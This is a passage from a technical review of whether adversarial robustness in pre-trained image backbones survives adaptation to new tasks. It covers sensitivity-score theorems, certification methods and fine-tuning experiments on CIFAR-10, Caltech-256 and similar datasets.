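| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 4.14 | 59.7 | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 9.4 | 213 | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 0.14 | 7.7 | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Both theorems held in every case, but the loss bound was 12 to 55 times the actual rise, which is too loose to be reassuring. A model that gives ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy loss of 2.3, so a bound of 8.6 does not rule out complete failure.

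Theorem 2 was more informative. Every image that met its condition survived the attack. But on CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 backbone, 42.2% of images were robust and only 13.4% met the condition, so the theorem accounted for about a third of the robustness measured under attack. In a repeat of the experiment, the share was 11.3%.

Images that met the condition at 8/255 often had some protection beyond that budget, but it was limited. Tripling the budget to 24/255 cut robust accuracy to 6.6%, so at most 6.6 of the 11.3 percentage points could have survived.

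### What the score predicts

The ImageNet backbone had a sensitivity score of 1.27 on ImageNet and 15.7 on CIFAR-10. Its developer could have measured the first score and concluded that the features were stable, but they would have moved twelve times as far on an adopter's CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training had made the backbone robust on images like those it was trained on, but not on the adopter's images.

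Image size was part of the cause. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 pixels to 256 by 256 to suit the backbone made them blocky and unlike ordinary photographs. Enlarging them only to 128 by 128 raised robust accuracy from 16% to 57% and lowered clean accuracy by six points. The sensitivity score fell only from 15.7 to 12.7, so an adopter who looked only at the score would have missed most of the benefit.

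The score also ranked some tasks wrongly. With the CIFAR-100 backbone, it was twice as high on Fashion-MNIST as on CIFAR-10, yet the Fashion-MNIST model had the higher robust accuracy, possibly because its classes had larger margins. A much higher score on the adopter's images than on the pre-training images is a useful warning, but small differences between tasks are weak evidence of which model will be more robust.

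Comparing scores across backbones requires even more care, because the scores depend on the scale of the features. Multiplying every feature by ten and dividing the head's weights by ten leaves the model's outputs unchanged but makes the score ten times as high.

In a separate experiment, Nern and colleagues compared robust and ordinary training. They trained a small network to estimate the orientation of simple shapes and then trained linear heads to estimate size, orientation and position. At a budget of 16/255, the score was 2.3 after adversarial training, 23.8 after ordinary training and 29.3 with random weights. The increase in error under attack, divided by the size of the head's weights, was 0.02 to 0.10 on the robust backbone and 1.2 to 3.3 on the ordinary one. This division removes the problem of scale, so the result is good evidence that the robust features were more stable, although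 the images were artificial and very simple.

### From an estimate to a certificate

Nern and colleagues suggest that attacks on a backbone could provide guarantees for models built from it. This would work only if the attack found the largest possible feature shift. PGD finds a large shift, but not necessarily the largest, so the measured score may be too low. In the earlier example, if an attack finds a shift of 1.0, a prediction with a tolerance of 1.5 appears safe. If a better attack can produce a shift of 1.6, the tolerance is exceeded and the prediction isn't guaranteed. The average can also mislead, because Theorem 2 needs the worst shift for each image, and a low average can include images whose features move far.

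A certificate needs an upper limit on the shift in features. *REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) describes how a company that offers a backbone as an online service can supply this limit. The adopter works out how far an image's features can move before the head's prediction changes, then sends this distance and the image to the service. The service returns the size of the smallest image perturbation that might move the features that far.

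To find this size, the service tries a perturbation radius and calculates a lower and an upper limit for each feature. It then combines the largest possible change in every feature into a limit on the total shift:

shift ≤ √( Σᵢ max(Lᵢ², Uᵢ²) )

where Lᵢ and Uᵢ are the lowest and highest possible changes in feature i. If the result is below the adopter's distance, the service tries a larger radius; otherwise it tries a smaller one. The search settles on a radius that is safe, though perhaps smaller than necessary. The method works with any head that the adopter can certify in feature space, linear or not, as long as the backbone stays frozen.

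Adversarial training did little to improve these certificates. Qu and colleagues pre-trained backbones on small ImageNet pictures and adapted them to photographs of house numbers. The average certified radius was 0.011 for an ordinary backbone, 0.014 for an adversarially trained one, and 0.275 for one trained with a penalty on the product of its layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

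The figure of 0.014 doesn't show that the adversarially trained backbone was easy to attack, because the calculation may have underestimated its robustness. Even the best result covers only small perturbations. These radii measure a perturbation's overall length (the ℓ₂ norm), and changing every value in a 32 by 32 colour image by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74.

The penalty works by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify the distance between two inputs. Multiplying the layers' spectral norms gives an upper bound on this constant, but the network reaches that bound only if every layer stretches the perturbation as much as it can. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two small CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same clean accuracy of 45%. The ordinary one had a Lipschitz bound of 7,618.8, and the one trained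 to keep the constant low had a bound of 15.2. The second also kept more of its accuracy as the perturbations grew. An accuracy of 45% is poor for CIFAR-10, so the comparison doesn't show that a strong backbone could have such a low bound without losing accuracy.

Randomised smoothing can limit the Lipschitz constant without retraining the backbone. The adopter adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages their features. A small change to the image barely alters the mixture of noisy copies, so it can't alter the average much. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) uses this to certify classifiers built on existing encoders. If every feature vector has length 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the constant is at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 3.2 for σ = 0.25. More noise lowers the constant but also blurs information the head needs. Smoothing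 also takes a lot of computation. Qu and colleagues give 10,000 noisy copies per input as typical for certifying a smoothed classifier.

### Heads that are not linear

Nern and colleagues say their theorems don't cover non-linear heads. The theorems are straightforward to extend to non-linear heads that don't magnify feature shifts too much, and several later papers extend them to such heads.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) proves a version for any classifier on top of a backbone. If the classifier's answer is constant within a distance r of the clean features, and the backbone magnifies distances from x by at most a factor of L, then no image perturbation smaller than r/L can change the answer, because it moves the features by less than L · r/L = r. With the earlier tolerance of 1.5 and an L of 10, the prediction would be safe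 against perturbations shorter than 0.15.

For a linear head, r is the right-hand side of Theorem 2. Khan and colleagues focus mainly on prototype heads, which store an example of each class and choose the nearest. For these, r is half the difference between the distance to the nearest wrong example and the distance to the right one. A general neural network head has no such simple formula, so the adopter would need a separate certification method to find r.

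Their training method adds random noise to each image and penalises the backbone when the features move more than L times as far as the image did. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this backbone with a prototype head kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while models trained without the penalty lost nearly all their accuracy.

But random noise rarely points in the worst direction, so the training doesn't ensure that L holds for an attacker's perturbation. Khan and colleagues therefore call the robustness empirical, not certified. They also trained each backbone and its heads on the same data set, so the experiment supports the theorem about heads but doesn't test transfer to a new task.

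Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) extend the loss bound in a similar way in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*. They show that the rise in loss is at most a constant times the average feature shift, provided that the loss, as a function of the features, has a limited Lipschitz constant. This result also covers heads with several layers. They then try to bound the feature shift by the loss used in adversarial contrastive learning, which trains a network to give clean and attacked versions of an image similar features. If this second bound held, a low training loss would directly imply robustness on later tasks. However, it is much less well supported than the first. They call their argument for it informal, and its constant depends on the choice of loss and the training schedule.

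*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) avoids assumptions about the head by measuring the shift in the whole network's logits instead of in the features. Its theorem adapts Nern and colleagues' result to compare two types of attack. The losses under the two attacks differ by at most a constant times the sum of the average logit shifts that each can cause, plus a sampling term.

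This bound applies to a fully fine-tuned model as well as to a frozen backbone with a new head. But it depends on logits that don't exist until the adopter has trained the model, so the developer can't use it to promise anything in advance. The adopter has to attack the finished model to estimate the bound, and at that point they could measure robust accuracy directly. The bound is more useful as a training target. Dai and colleagues, for example, penalise large logit shifts while training a model to resist new kinds of attack.

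### What fine-tuning does to the guarantee

Full fine-tuning replaces the backbone g with a new one, g′, but the developer's measurements describe only g. A simple limit on how much the sensitivity can grow follows directly from the triangle inequality, though it is not a published theorem.

Suppose fine-tuning moves the feature vector by at most d at every clean image and at every perturbed version of it within the budget. Let s be the largest feature shift an attack could cause in the original backbone at image x. Then

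‖g′(x + δ) − g′(x)‖ ≤ ‖g′(x + δ) − g(x + δ)‖ + ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ + ‖g(x) − g′(x)‖ ≤ d + s + d

The largest shift is therefore at most s + 2d. The same holds for the average over images, so the sensitivity score also grows by at most 2d.

In the earlier example, the prediction tolerated a shift of 1.5 and the original backbone allowed a shift of 1.0. If the margin and weights are unchanged, the guarantee still holds when d is 0.2, because the new limit of 1.4 is below 1.5, but it is lost when d is 0.3 and the limit rises to 1.6. The prediction may still be robust in that case.

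Fine-tuning normally changes the margin too, so an adopter would have to remeasure it on the finished model. If the head stays fixed, the drift counts only once. After fine-tuning, the perturbed features lie within d + s of the original clean features, which are at least 1.5 from any boundary, so any d below 0.5 preserves the original prediction.

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't control d. The training loss depends only on clean images, and two networks can agree on all of those and still differ greatly on perturbed versions of them. To control d, a penalty that keeps features close to their original positions would have to apply to perturbed images as well as clean ones. The adopter would then need to search for the perturbations that cause the greatest drift, which is a form of adversarial training.

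The drift can be large in practice. Nern and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 raised the CIFAR-100 backbone's sensitivity score from 0.98 to 8.93. If both estimates are close to the true values, d must have been at least (8.93 − 0.98)/2, or about 4, which is far more than most predictions could tolerate.

An adopter could try to calculate d from the change in the weights, which is known exactly. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reviews earlier bounds of this kind. One, by Tsai and colleagues, bounds the effect of changing a single layer by multiplying the size of the change by the norms of all later layers. The review calls such bounds pessimistic because they assume the worst case at every layer. For example, if ten later layers each have a norm of 2, the bound multiplies a change of 0.01 by 1,024 and allows the features to move by about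 10. Such bounds therefore don't give a useful limit on d even when the weight changes are small, like those Ban and Dong measured in the early layers of fine-tuned networks.

Weng and colleagues, also covered in the review, calculated how far a network's weights can move before a prediction might change. Their approach assumes that the model keeps making the same kind of prediction, but an adopter replaces the head and the classes, so the features need to stay stable instead.

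A theoretical model in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) suggests why training more weights could reduce robustness. In a two-class task with many features, a model that can adjust more of its weights can reach good accuracy by combining many features that are each only weakly related to the label, and an attacker can easily disturb such features. The paper presents the analysis as preliminary. It describes a tendency in a simplified setting and does not bound the effect on a real backbone.

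### Settings where robustness provably transfers

Other theoretical work shows that, for some simplified kinds of data, adversarial pre-training can be enough for robustness even when the adopter trains only on clean data.

*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) assumes that each input is a mixture of a few hidden features plus noise. Adversarial pre-training can make the backbone robust by leading each neuron to respond to just one hidden feature, and a head trained on clean data then inherits that robustness. With ordinary pre-training, a network can minimise the clean loss with neurons that mix many features, and an attacker can exploit all those features at once. The paper shows this weakness in only some of the networks that minimise the clean loss, so it doesn't prove that ordinary pre-training always fails.

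Watkins, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning*, consider a backbone trained on several tasks and a new task that suits a linear head on the same features. They derive how fast the extra error under attack falls, and conclude that adversarial training on diverse tasks helps protect a new task with little data. They make the strong assumption that the old and new tasks share good features. The ImageNet backbone's high sensitivity on CIFAR-10 suggests that the features may be good enough for clean accuracy without being stable on the new images.

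*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) contains the strongest positive result so far. It studies a simplified transformer whose weights stay frozen after adversarial pre-training. The adopter includes clean labelled examples in the input, and the model infers the new task from them. Kumano proves that the gap between the model's error under attack and the lowest error any classifier could achieve under attack shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of examples. A model with ordinary pre-training can't reach this optimum, even with unlimited data.

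Suppose two classes are centred on (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the two coordinates have variances of 1 and 0.01. On clean data, the best classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. The second coordinate is reliable on clean data, but an attacker can cancel its average signal by shifting it by just 0.1.

The best robust classifier adds a constant τ to each variance before dividing, and τ grows with the attacker's budget. In this example, a τ of 1 corresponds to a budget of about 0.51 and gives weights of 0.5 and 0.099, so the classifier relies mainly on the coordinate that is harder to cancel. This lowers clean accuracy somewhat, and Kumano proves that such a loss can remain even with unlimited data. The robust model also needs more examples than an ordinary one to get equally close to its own optimum.

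Kumano's theorem shows that robustness can transfer to unseen tasks without further adversarial training. However, every task in the proof is a rotation of the same pair of classes, so the means and variances are otherwise identical. Pre-training therefore teaches the model exactly how much to discount each kind of signal in the new task. Developers of image backbones have no such assurance about the tasks that adopters will choose.

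## Experiments on whether a backbone's robustness survives ordinary adaptation

Robustness built into a backbone survives best when adopters freeze the backbone. In most experiments, training only a linear head on clean images keeps a useful part of the robustness, while ordinary training that changes the backbone's features removes most of it. Parameter-efficient methods do little better than full fine-tuning, even though they leave nearly all the original weights unchanged. The main exception is a backbone whose features are already unstable on the adopter's images, because freezing it preserves the instability.

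Most of these experiments use white-box attacks on the adapted model, which test robustness more strictly than attacks by someone who has only the backbone.

### How developers make robust backbones

Most robust backbones come from supervised adversarial training. The developer trains a classifier on PGD examples, then removes the last layer and releases the rest. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested two vision transformers of this kind, a standard ViT and a Swin, which processes an image in local windows. Both were trained on ImageNet with three-step PGD and a budget of 4/255.

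Three PGD steps roughly quadruple the backward passes in pre-training. Kumano suggests that a developer could recover the extra cost by licensing the backbone, because adopters would gain robustness at little cost. That plan depends on the robustness surviving adaptation.

Developers who pre-train without labels need a different loss for the attack. A common choice comes from contrastive learning, which makes two altered views of each image, for example by cropping and recolouring it. The network learns to give these two views similar features and to keep different images apart. For one view, the loss is

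L = −log( exp(s₊/τ) / ( exp(s₊/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ) )

where s₊ is the cosine similarity with the other view of the same image, sⱼ is the similarity with another image j, and the constant τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences.

Suppose τ is 0.5, the two views have a similarity of 0.9, and three other images each have a similarity of 0.1. The loss is then 0.47. If a perturbation cuts the similarity between the views to 0.2 and raises the similarity with one of the other images to 0.6, the loss rises to 1.58. PGD can search for such a perturbation without a label for the image. The developer then trains the network to keep the two views similar despite the attack.

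*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) describes several methods based on this idea. ACL (adversarial contrastive learning) and RoCL (robust contrastive learning) both attack the contrastive loss directly. ACL also keeps separate normalisation statistics for clean and attacked images. In DeACL, the developer first trains an ordinary backbone without labels, then adversarially trains a second network to reproduce its features, so only the second stage involves an attack.

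According to Çağatan and colleagues, these methods still don't match supervised adversarial training. Most studies of them have used small data sets such as CIFAR-10, though one group ran ACL on ImageNet by training on a selected subset of the images.

### Linear probing against full fine-tuning

Nern and colleagues compared three ways of adapting the two supervised robust backbones on which they had checked their theorems. They trained only a linear head, fine-tuned the whole network, or trained the head first and then fine-tuned everything. Researchers use the third method to keep a randomly initialized head from disrupting good features early in training. Nern and colleagues trained only on clean images and used 20-step white-box PGD as the attack.

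Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy, in percent. The budgets were again 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 backbone and 1/255 for the ImageNet one, so robust accuracies can be compared only within the same half of the table.

| Backbone | Adopter's task | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9 / 42.2 | 94.2 / 3.9 | 93.9 / 1.4 |
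| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84.0 / 56.2 | 95.1 / 40.0 | 95.0 / 36.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5 / 56.8 | 90.1 / 7.5 | 89.2 / 27.1 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.4 / 15.8 | 98.6 / 38.4 | 98.5 / 44.5 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2 / 0 | 95.7 / 63.5 | 95.6 / 73.9 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2 / 85.3 | 93.9 / 85.8 | 93.9 / 85.9 |

With the CIFAR-100 backbone, linear probing gave the most robust model on every task. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by 23 points but cut robust accuracy from 42.2% to 3.9%. An adopter who looked only at clean accuracy would prefer the fine-tuned model without noticing that it had lost most of its robustness.

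The order was reversed with the ImageNet backbone. Full fine-tuning gave higher robust accuracy than linear probing on both CIFAR-10 (38.4% versus 15.8%) and Fashion-MNIST (63.5% versus zero). The three methods were practically equal on the Intel photographs.

A likely cause is the difference between the pre-training images and the adopter's images. Linear probing leaves the backbone's features unchanged, so the model inherits their stability on the new images. The CIFAR-100 backbone was stable on CIFAR-10 until full fine-tuning raised its sensitivity score. The ImageNet backbone was already unstable on the small images, and full fine-tuning lowered its sensitivity scores from 15.7 to 12.6 on CIFAR-10 and from 53.2 to 9.0 on Fashion-MNIST. Fine-tuning can also change the scale of the features, so these changes in score are only a rough guide to robustness.

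Nern and colleagues suggest that a high score before adaptation may identify the cases where full fine-tuning preserves more robustness than linear probing. They call this a first indication, and it rests on two backbones and three tasks.

Another of their experiments isolates the effect of changing the images. They kept the robust CIFAR-100 backbone unchanged, added noise or blur to the CIFAR-100 images, and trained new linear heads on the altered images. The strongest blur lowered clean accuracy only from 67.3% to 63.9%, but it lowered robust accuracy by about a quarter, from 46.8% to 35.5%. The strongest noise lowered robust accuracy to 40.9%.

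The reversal is less certain, because part of it may come from how the researchers resized the images. When they enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures to only 128 pixels, linear probing reached 57% robust accuracy, above the 38.4% that full fine-tuning achieved at 256 pixels. Nobody retested full fine-tuning at 128 pixels, so its advantage might shrink or disappear at that size.

The attack budget was also small. A model can resist a change of 1/255 with much less stable features than it would need for 8/255, and even models built from ordinary backbones resist some attacks at 1/255. Nern and colleagues did not fine-tune an ordinary ImageNet backbone for comparison, so some of the 38.4% may have nothing to do with adversarial pre-training.

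Training the head before fine-tuning the whole model improved on full fine-tuning alone for every task with the ImageNet backbone, but only for Intel Image with the CIFAR-100 backbone. These models also had half as many epochs of full fine-tuning as the others, which could explain some of the gains. Hua and colleagues later proposed a version of this sequence that uses adversarial training in both stages.

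### Changing a few weights can be enough

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so changing fewer might preserve the backbone's robustness. Hua and colleagues tested this by applying six ordinary fine-tuning methods to their robust ViT and Swin backbones. They used full fine-tuning, linear probing and four parameter-efficient methods: LoRA, adapters (small trainable modules in each layer), bias tuning and prompt tuning. Bias tuning trains only the head and the constants that each layer adds to its outputs. Prompt tuning adds ten trainable vectors to each layer's input.

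The adopters' tasks were CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a set of object photographs in 256 categories. The table gives percent accuracy on unmodified images (clean) and under ten-step white-box PGD with a budget of 8/255 (robust).

| Method | ViT, CIFAR-10 | ViT, Caltech-256 | Swin, CIFAR-10 | Swin, Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 97.6 / 9.6 | 80.0 / 6.4 | 98.7 / 0.9 | 87.9 / 0.2 |
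| Adapters | 97.7 / 8.2 | 85.6 / 9.7 | 98.7 / 4.3 | 87.4 / 3.9 |
| LoRA | 97.8 / 21.6 | 84.9 / 6.5 | 98.5 / 13.5 | 87.2 / 1.5 |
| Bias tuning | 98.0 / 9.4 | 86.7 / 4.1 | 98.8 / 7.1 | 88.5 / 0.8 |
| Prompt tuning | 97.5 / 10.2 | 85.3 / 9.0 | 98.4 / 14.6 | 86.6 / 11.5 |
| Linear probing | 89.6 / 19.9 | 82.9 / 32.7 | 90.3 / 21.9 | 85.0 / 47.1 |

Linear probing kept far more robustness than any other method on Caltech-256. With the Swin backbone, its robust accuracy was 47.1%, compared with 0.2% for full fine-tuning, and its clean accuracy was only three points lower. This is the best evidence here that an adopter can get real protection without doing any adversarial training. The protection almost certainly came from the backbone, because linear heads on ordinary backbones stayed below 2% robust accuracy even when Hua and colleagues trained those heads adversarially.

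On CIFAR-10, linear probing lost eight points of clean accuracy and had a much smaller advantage in robustness. With the ViT, LoRA kept slightly more robustness than linear probing. Hua and colleagues think a linear head can't adapt ImageNet features well enough to CIFAR-10.

The parameter-efficient methods lost most of the robustness even though they changed very little of the model. Bias tuning left every weight matrix unchanged, yet the Swin model kept only 0.8% robust accuracy on Caltech-256. Small changes in many layers can add up, and training on clean images does nothing to keep the features stable under attack. An adopter therefore can't judge how much robustness remains by counting the parameters that changed.

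Earlier measurements found that attacks made on an ordinary backbone transfer very well to LoRA models, because these models remain so similar to the backbone. But in Hua and colleagues' tests, LoRA models built on a hardened backbone had changed enough to lose most of its robustness. Hua and colleagues didn't attack these models with examples made on the hardened backbone, so it is unclear whether such examples would transfer equally well.

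The backbones were trained against perturbations of up to 4/255, half the maximum size used in these tests. Tests at 4/255 would give higher robust accuracies, and might show that fine-tuning left more protection against small perturbations than these results suggest.

Hua and colleagues' results also show that a difference between data sets can't fully explain the reversal in Nern and colleagues' experiment. Both groups adapted robust ImageNet backbones to enlarged CIFAR-10 images, but Nern and colleagues found that full fine-tuning was more robust than linear probing, while Hua and colleagues found the opposite with both of their backbones. The groups used different architectures and training settings, and Hua and colleagues tested with a budget eight times as large. Perhaps fine-tuning on the new images gives some resistance to very small perturbations but removes the resistance to larger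 ones.

In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) saw a similar loss with a different kind of robustness, resistance to ordinary image damage such as blur and noise. They argue that full fine-tuning can erase robust features learned during pre-training. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, models whose pre-training had included special image alterations were no more resistant to damage than an ordinary model. Robustness to damage carried over better in object detection and segmentation. The damage in these tests was not designed to fool the model, so the results only suggest what may happen under attack.

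### Robustness rises and then falls during fine-tuning

Most studies attack only the finished model, so they can't show when robustness was lost. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* tested models throughout training, every 50 steps at first and less often later. It adapted a vision transformer to five data sets with seven methods and attacked the models with 15-step PGD at a budget of 1/255. The backbone had ordinary pre-training on ImageNet-21k, a set of 14 million images, so the experiment tracks the small amount of robustness that ordinary models have at this budget.

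With every method the researchers used, robustness rose with clean accuracy at first, peaked within three epochs and then declined. On Caltech-256, several methods reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 steps, while robust accuracy peaked at about 25% near step 400 and ended at about 10%. Robust accuracy fell fastest while the models gained about their last ten points of clean accuracy.

According to the researchers, the new weights start out random and first learn to use the backbone's existing features, which improves both kinds of accuracy. Later, the model learns the easily disturbed features that their theoretical analysis describes. The decline was gentler on CIFAR-10 than on the dog-breed and bird-species datasets, whose classes differ in finer details.

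To compare methods, the researchers plotted the clean and robust accuracy of each intermediate model. They kept the points that no other point from the same method beat on both measures, and calculated the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means the method offers better combinations of clean and robust accuracy. Bias tuning had the largest area on CIFAR-10, at 0.21, and linear probing the smallest, at 0.06. On Caltech-256, a compact form of adapter had the largest area, at 0.34, compared with 0.24 for linear probing.

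Linear probing did poorly here but well in Hua and colleagues' experiment, probably because an ordinary backbone has little robustness to preserve. The area also reflects the best results reached during training, including early ones, while Hua and colleagues measured the models at the end. Bias tuning can score well on the area and still lose most of a robust backbone's protection by the end of training.

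An adopter might try stopping fine-tuning early, near the peak in robustness, and accepting somewhat lower clean accuracy. That could work better with a robust backbone, which has more robustness to lose, but the researchers leave adversarially trained models to future work. To find the peak, the adopter would have to attack the model repeatedly during training. Testing on unfamiliar kinds of picture isn't a substitute. When the researchers fine-tuned models on one style, such as clip art, and tested them on others, accuracy on the other styles levelled off and then fell only slightly.

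### What ordinary backbones pass on

An ordinary backbone can pass its weaknesses on to the models adapted from it. *ImageNet Pre-training Also Transfers Non-robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2023), which Nern and colleagues cite, found that fragile features underlie fragile adapted models. If some ordinary backbones are less fragile than others, an adopter could try to choose a safer one without needing anyone to train it adversarially.

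Çağatan and colleagues tested this idea on eight ResNet-50 backbones with ordinary pre-training on ImageNet, seven without labels and one with labels. The attacks included perturbations made for each image and universal ones. They measured vulnerability as the percentage of clean accuracy that a model lost under attack. MoCo v3, a contrastive method, was the least vulnerable on ImageNet, where its accuracy fell from 74.6% to 40.5%, a loss of 46%. The backbone trained with labels lost 55%.

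After linear probing on other classification tasks, the most vulnerable backbones still tended to produce the most vulnerable models. The correlation between vulnerability on ImageNet and average vulnerability on the new tasks was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. It was 0.88 for per-image attacks and 0.94 for universal perturbations. Someone who planned to freeze the backbone could therefore learn a good deal from tests on ImageNet.

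Full fine-tuning left the correlation for universal perturbations almost unchanged, at 0.93, but reduced the correlation for per-image attacks to 0.36. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that universal perturbations exploit weaknesses that exist throughout the feature space and remain after fine-tuning. That would also fit Ban and Dong's finding that the earliest layers change least. Eight backbones are too few to measure a correlation precisely. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about −0.46 to 0.85 for the correlation of 0.36, which does not rule out a strong relationship.

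These models were also less vulnerable on average after full fine-tuning than after linear probing. Per-image attacks removed 49% of clean accuracy after full fine-tuning and 60% after linear probing. But full fine-tuning usually made robust backbones more vulnerable than linear probing did, since they had much more robustness to lose.

To find out why fine-tuning weakened the correlation, Çağatan and colleagues compared how far an attack turned the model's logits with how far it turned the backbone's features. They calculated

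D = average of (1 − cos(logits before, logits after)) / average of (1 − cos(features before, features after))

A D of 3 means that the change in direction, measured this way, is three times as large in the logits as in the features. Two backbones trained with contrastive methods were linearly probed on CIFAR-10. The one trained with SwAV had a D of 3.1 and lost 79% of its accuracy, while the one trained with SimCLR had a D of 1.5 and lost 58%. Across the probed models, differences in D accounted for 56% to 85% of the variation in vulnerability.

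After fine-tuning, D accounted for only 5% to 52% of the variation. The SwAV model lost 17% of its accuracy, even though D was still 1.7. Çağatan and colleagues think that fine-tuning lets the head's predictions stay stable when the features turn. However, they used one-step FGSM for this analysis, and a stronger attack might have found weaknesses in the backbone that FGSM missed.

### Segmentation and detection

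The choice of backbone mattered much less in segmentation. Çağatan and colleagues combined the same frozen backbones with DeepLabV3+, a segmentation network much larger than a linear head. Clean scores on a standard benchmark were between 74 and 78, and attacks reduced them to between 16 and 21, a loss of 73% to 78% for each backbone. The researchers found no strong correlation between these losses and vulnerability on ImageNet.

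They think that the attacks mainly exploited the segmentation network, which the adopter adds and trains. If so, this would seriously limit the protection that hardening a backbone can provide, because an attacker with white-box access could avoid the hardened part. But the attacks may also have been so strong that every model failed, leaving little measurable difference between them. Attacking the backbone's features and the segmentation network separately could help distinguish these explanations.

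In object detection, backbones still differed in vulnerability, but the differences no longer followed the ImageNet results. With frozen backbones on a set of photographs of people, the losses ranged from 75% to 85%. A backbone trained with VICReg was among the least vulnerable in classification but lost 84% in detection. On the larger COCO benchmark, the losses ranged from 50% to 67%. Vulnerability in classification is therefore a poor guide for an adopter building a detector.

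None of these backbones had adversarial training, so the experiments don't test whether a hardened backbone would help with segmentation or detection. They do show that we couldn't determine this from its robustness in classification alone.

### Larger perturbations and patches

The most important attackers to stop are those who have only the backbone, and experiments with white-box attacks don't show how well a hardened backbone resists them. Zhou, Hu and colleagues tested this with their universal attack, AdvEncoder. They adversarially trained a SimCLR backbone on ImageNet, following ACL, and used it for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

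The adversarial training only slightly reduced the success of AdvEncoder's perturbation, and the attack succeeded again when the researchers strengthened the perturbation. The training did not affect the success of AdvEncoder's patch. The researchers tested one backbone on one task and show the results only in charts.

The attack's success with a stronger perturbation is unsurprising, because adversarial training prepares a network only for perturbations up to a chosen size. Its weak effect at lower strengths is more worrying. One possible reason is the change from ImageNet to enlarged CIFAR-10 images, which also made Nern and colleagues' ImageNet backbone much less stable. Another is that the self-supervised training produced only limited robustness.

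The patch works differently from the perturbations used in training. A perturbation may change every colour value in the image, but only by a few brightness steps. A patch leaves most of the image alone and replaces the rest:

x_adv = x · (1 − m) + p · m

where p is the patch and m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. Inside the square, a value can change from 0 to 255.

The images in these experiments were 64 by 64 pixels, so a patch covering 3% of the area replaces about 123 pixels, or 369 colour values. If each value changes by half the full brightness range, the change has an overall length (ℓ₂ norm) of about 9.6. Changing all 12,288 values in the image by 8/255, a typical training budget, gives a length of about 3.5. The patch therefore far exceeds that budget in both its largest change to any value and its overall length.

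A developer who wanted protection against patches would have to include them in adversarial training or use a separate defence. An adopter learns nothing about a model's resistance to printed patches from robust accuracy measured with small perturbations.

### Better clean accuracy on new tasks

Adopters may have a reason to choose a robust backbone even if they don't expect an attack. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared the clean-image accuracy of robust and ordinary ImageNet backbones on 12 classification tasks in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* For each task, they selected the best architecture and, for the robust models, the best training budget.

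Frozen robust backbones reached 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and 81.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 81.3% and 60.1% for frozen ordinary ones. On most other tasks the gain was a few points or less. Full fine-tuning narrowed the gaps, with robust backbones reaching 98.7% on CIFAR-10 and 89.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 97.7% and 86.2% for ordinary ones. Robust backbones also helped in object detection and segmentation.

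The advantage appeared even though adversarial training had lowered accuracy on ImageNet. For one architecture, ImageNet accuracy was 73.7% with ordinary training and 56.8% with adversarial training, but the adversarially trained version did better on CIFAR-10, at 97.3% against 96.1%. Salman and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads a network to use features closer to those people use, though they say this explanation needs further testing.

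Salman and colleagues compared clean accuracy, but their results can be mistaken for evidence that robustness transfers, because "robust models transfer better" could describe either benefit. Full fine-tuning gave their highest accuracies, but it also removed nearly all the robustness in several of the experiments by Nern and colleagues and by Hua and colleagues. An adopter could therefore gain clean accuracy from a robust backbone and still end up with a model that is easy to attack.

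The training budget that gave the best clean accuracy also varied between tasks. Measured by overall length, it was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large for most of the others. Salman and colleagues think that tasks with fine distinctions between classes need details that a larger budget teaches the network to ignore. On a 224 by 224 image with values from 0 to 1, a length of 3 spread evenly changes each colour value by about two brightness steps, and a length of 0.3 changes it by only a fifth of a step. A developer who chose the budget to maximise clean accuracy would often release a backbone with very little protection to pass on.

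## Experiments on adversarial training during adaptation

Adopters who can't inherit enough robustness from a backbone can train the model on adversarial images throughout adaptation. This robust fine-tuning helps even when the backbone is already robust. Hua and colleagues fully fine-tuned a robust Swin backbone on Caltech-256 and got 0.2% robust accuracy with clean training images and 49.1% with adversarial ones.

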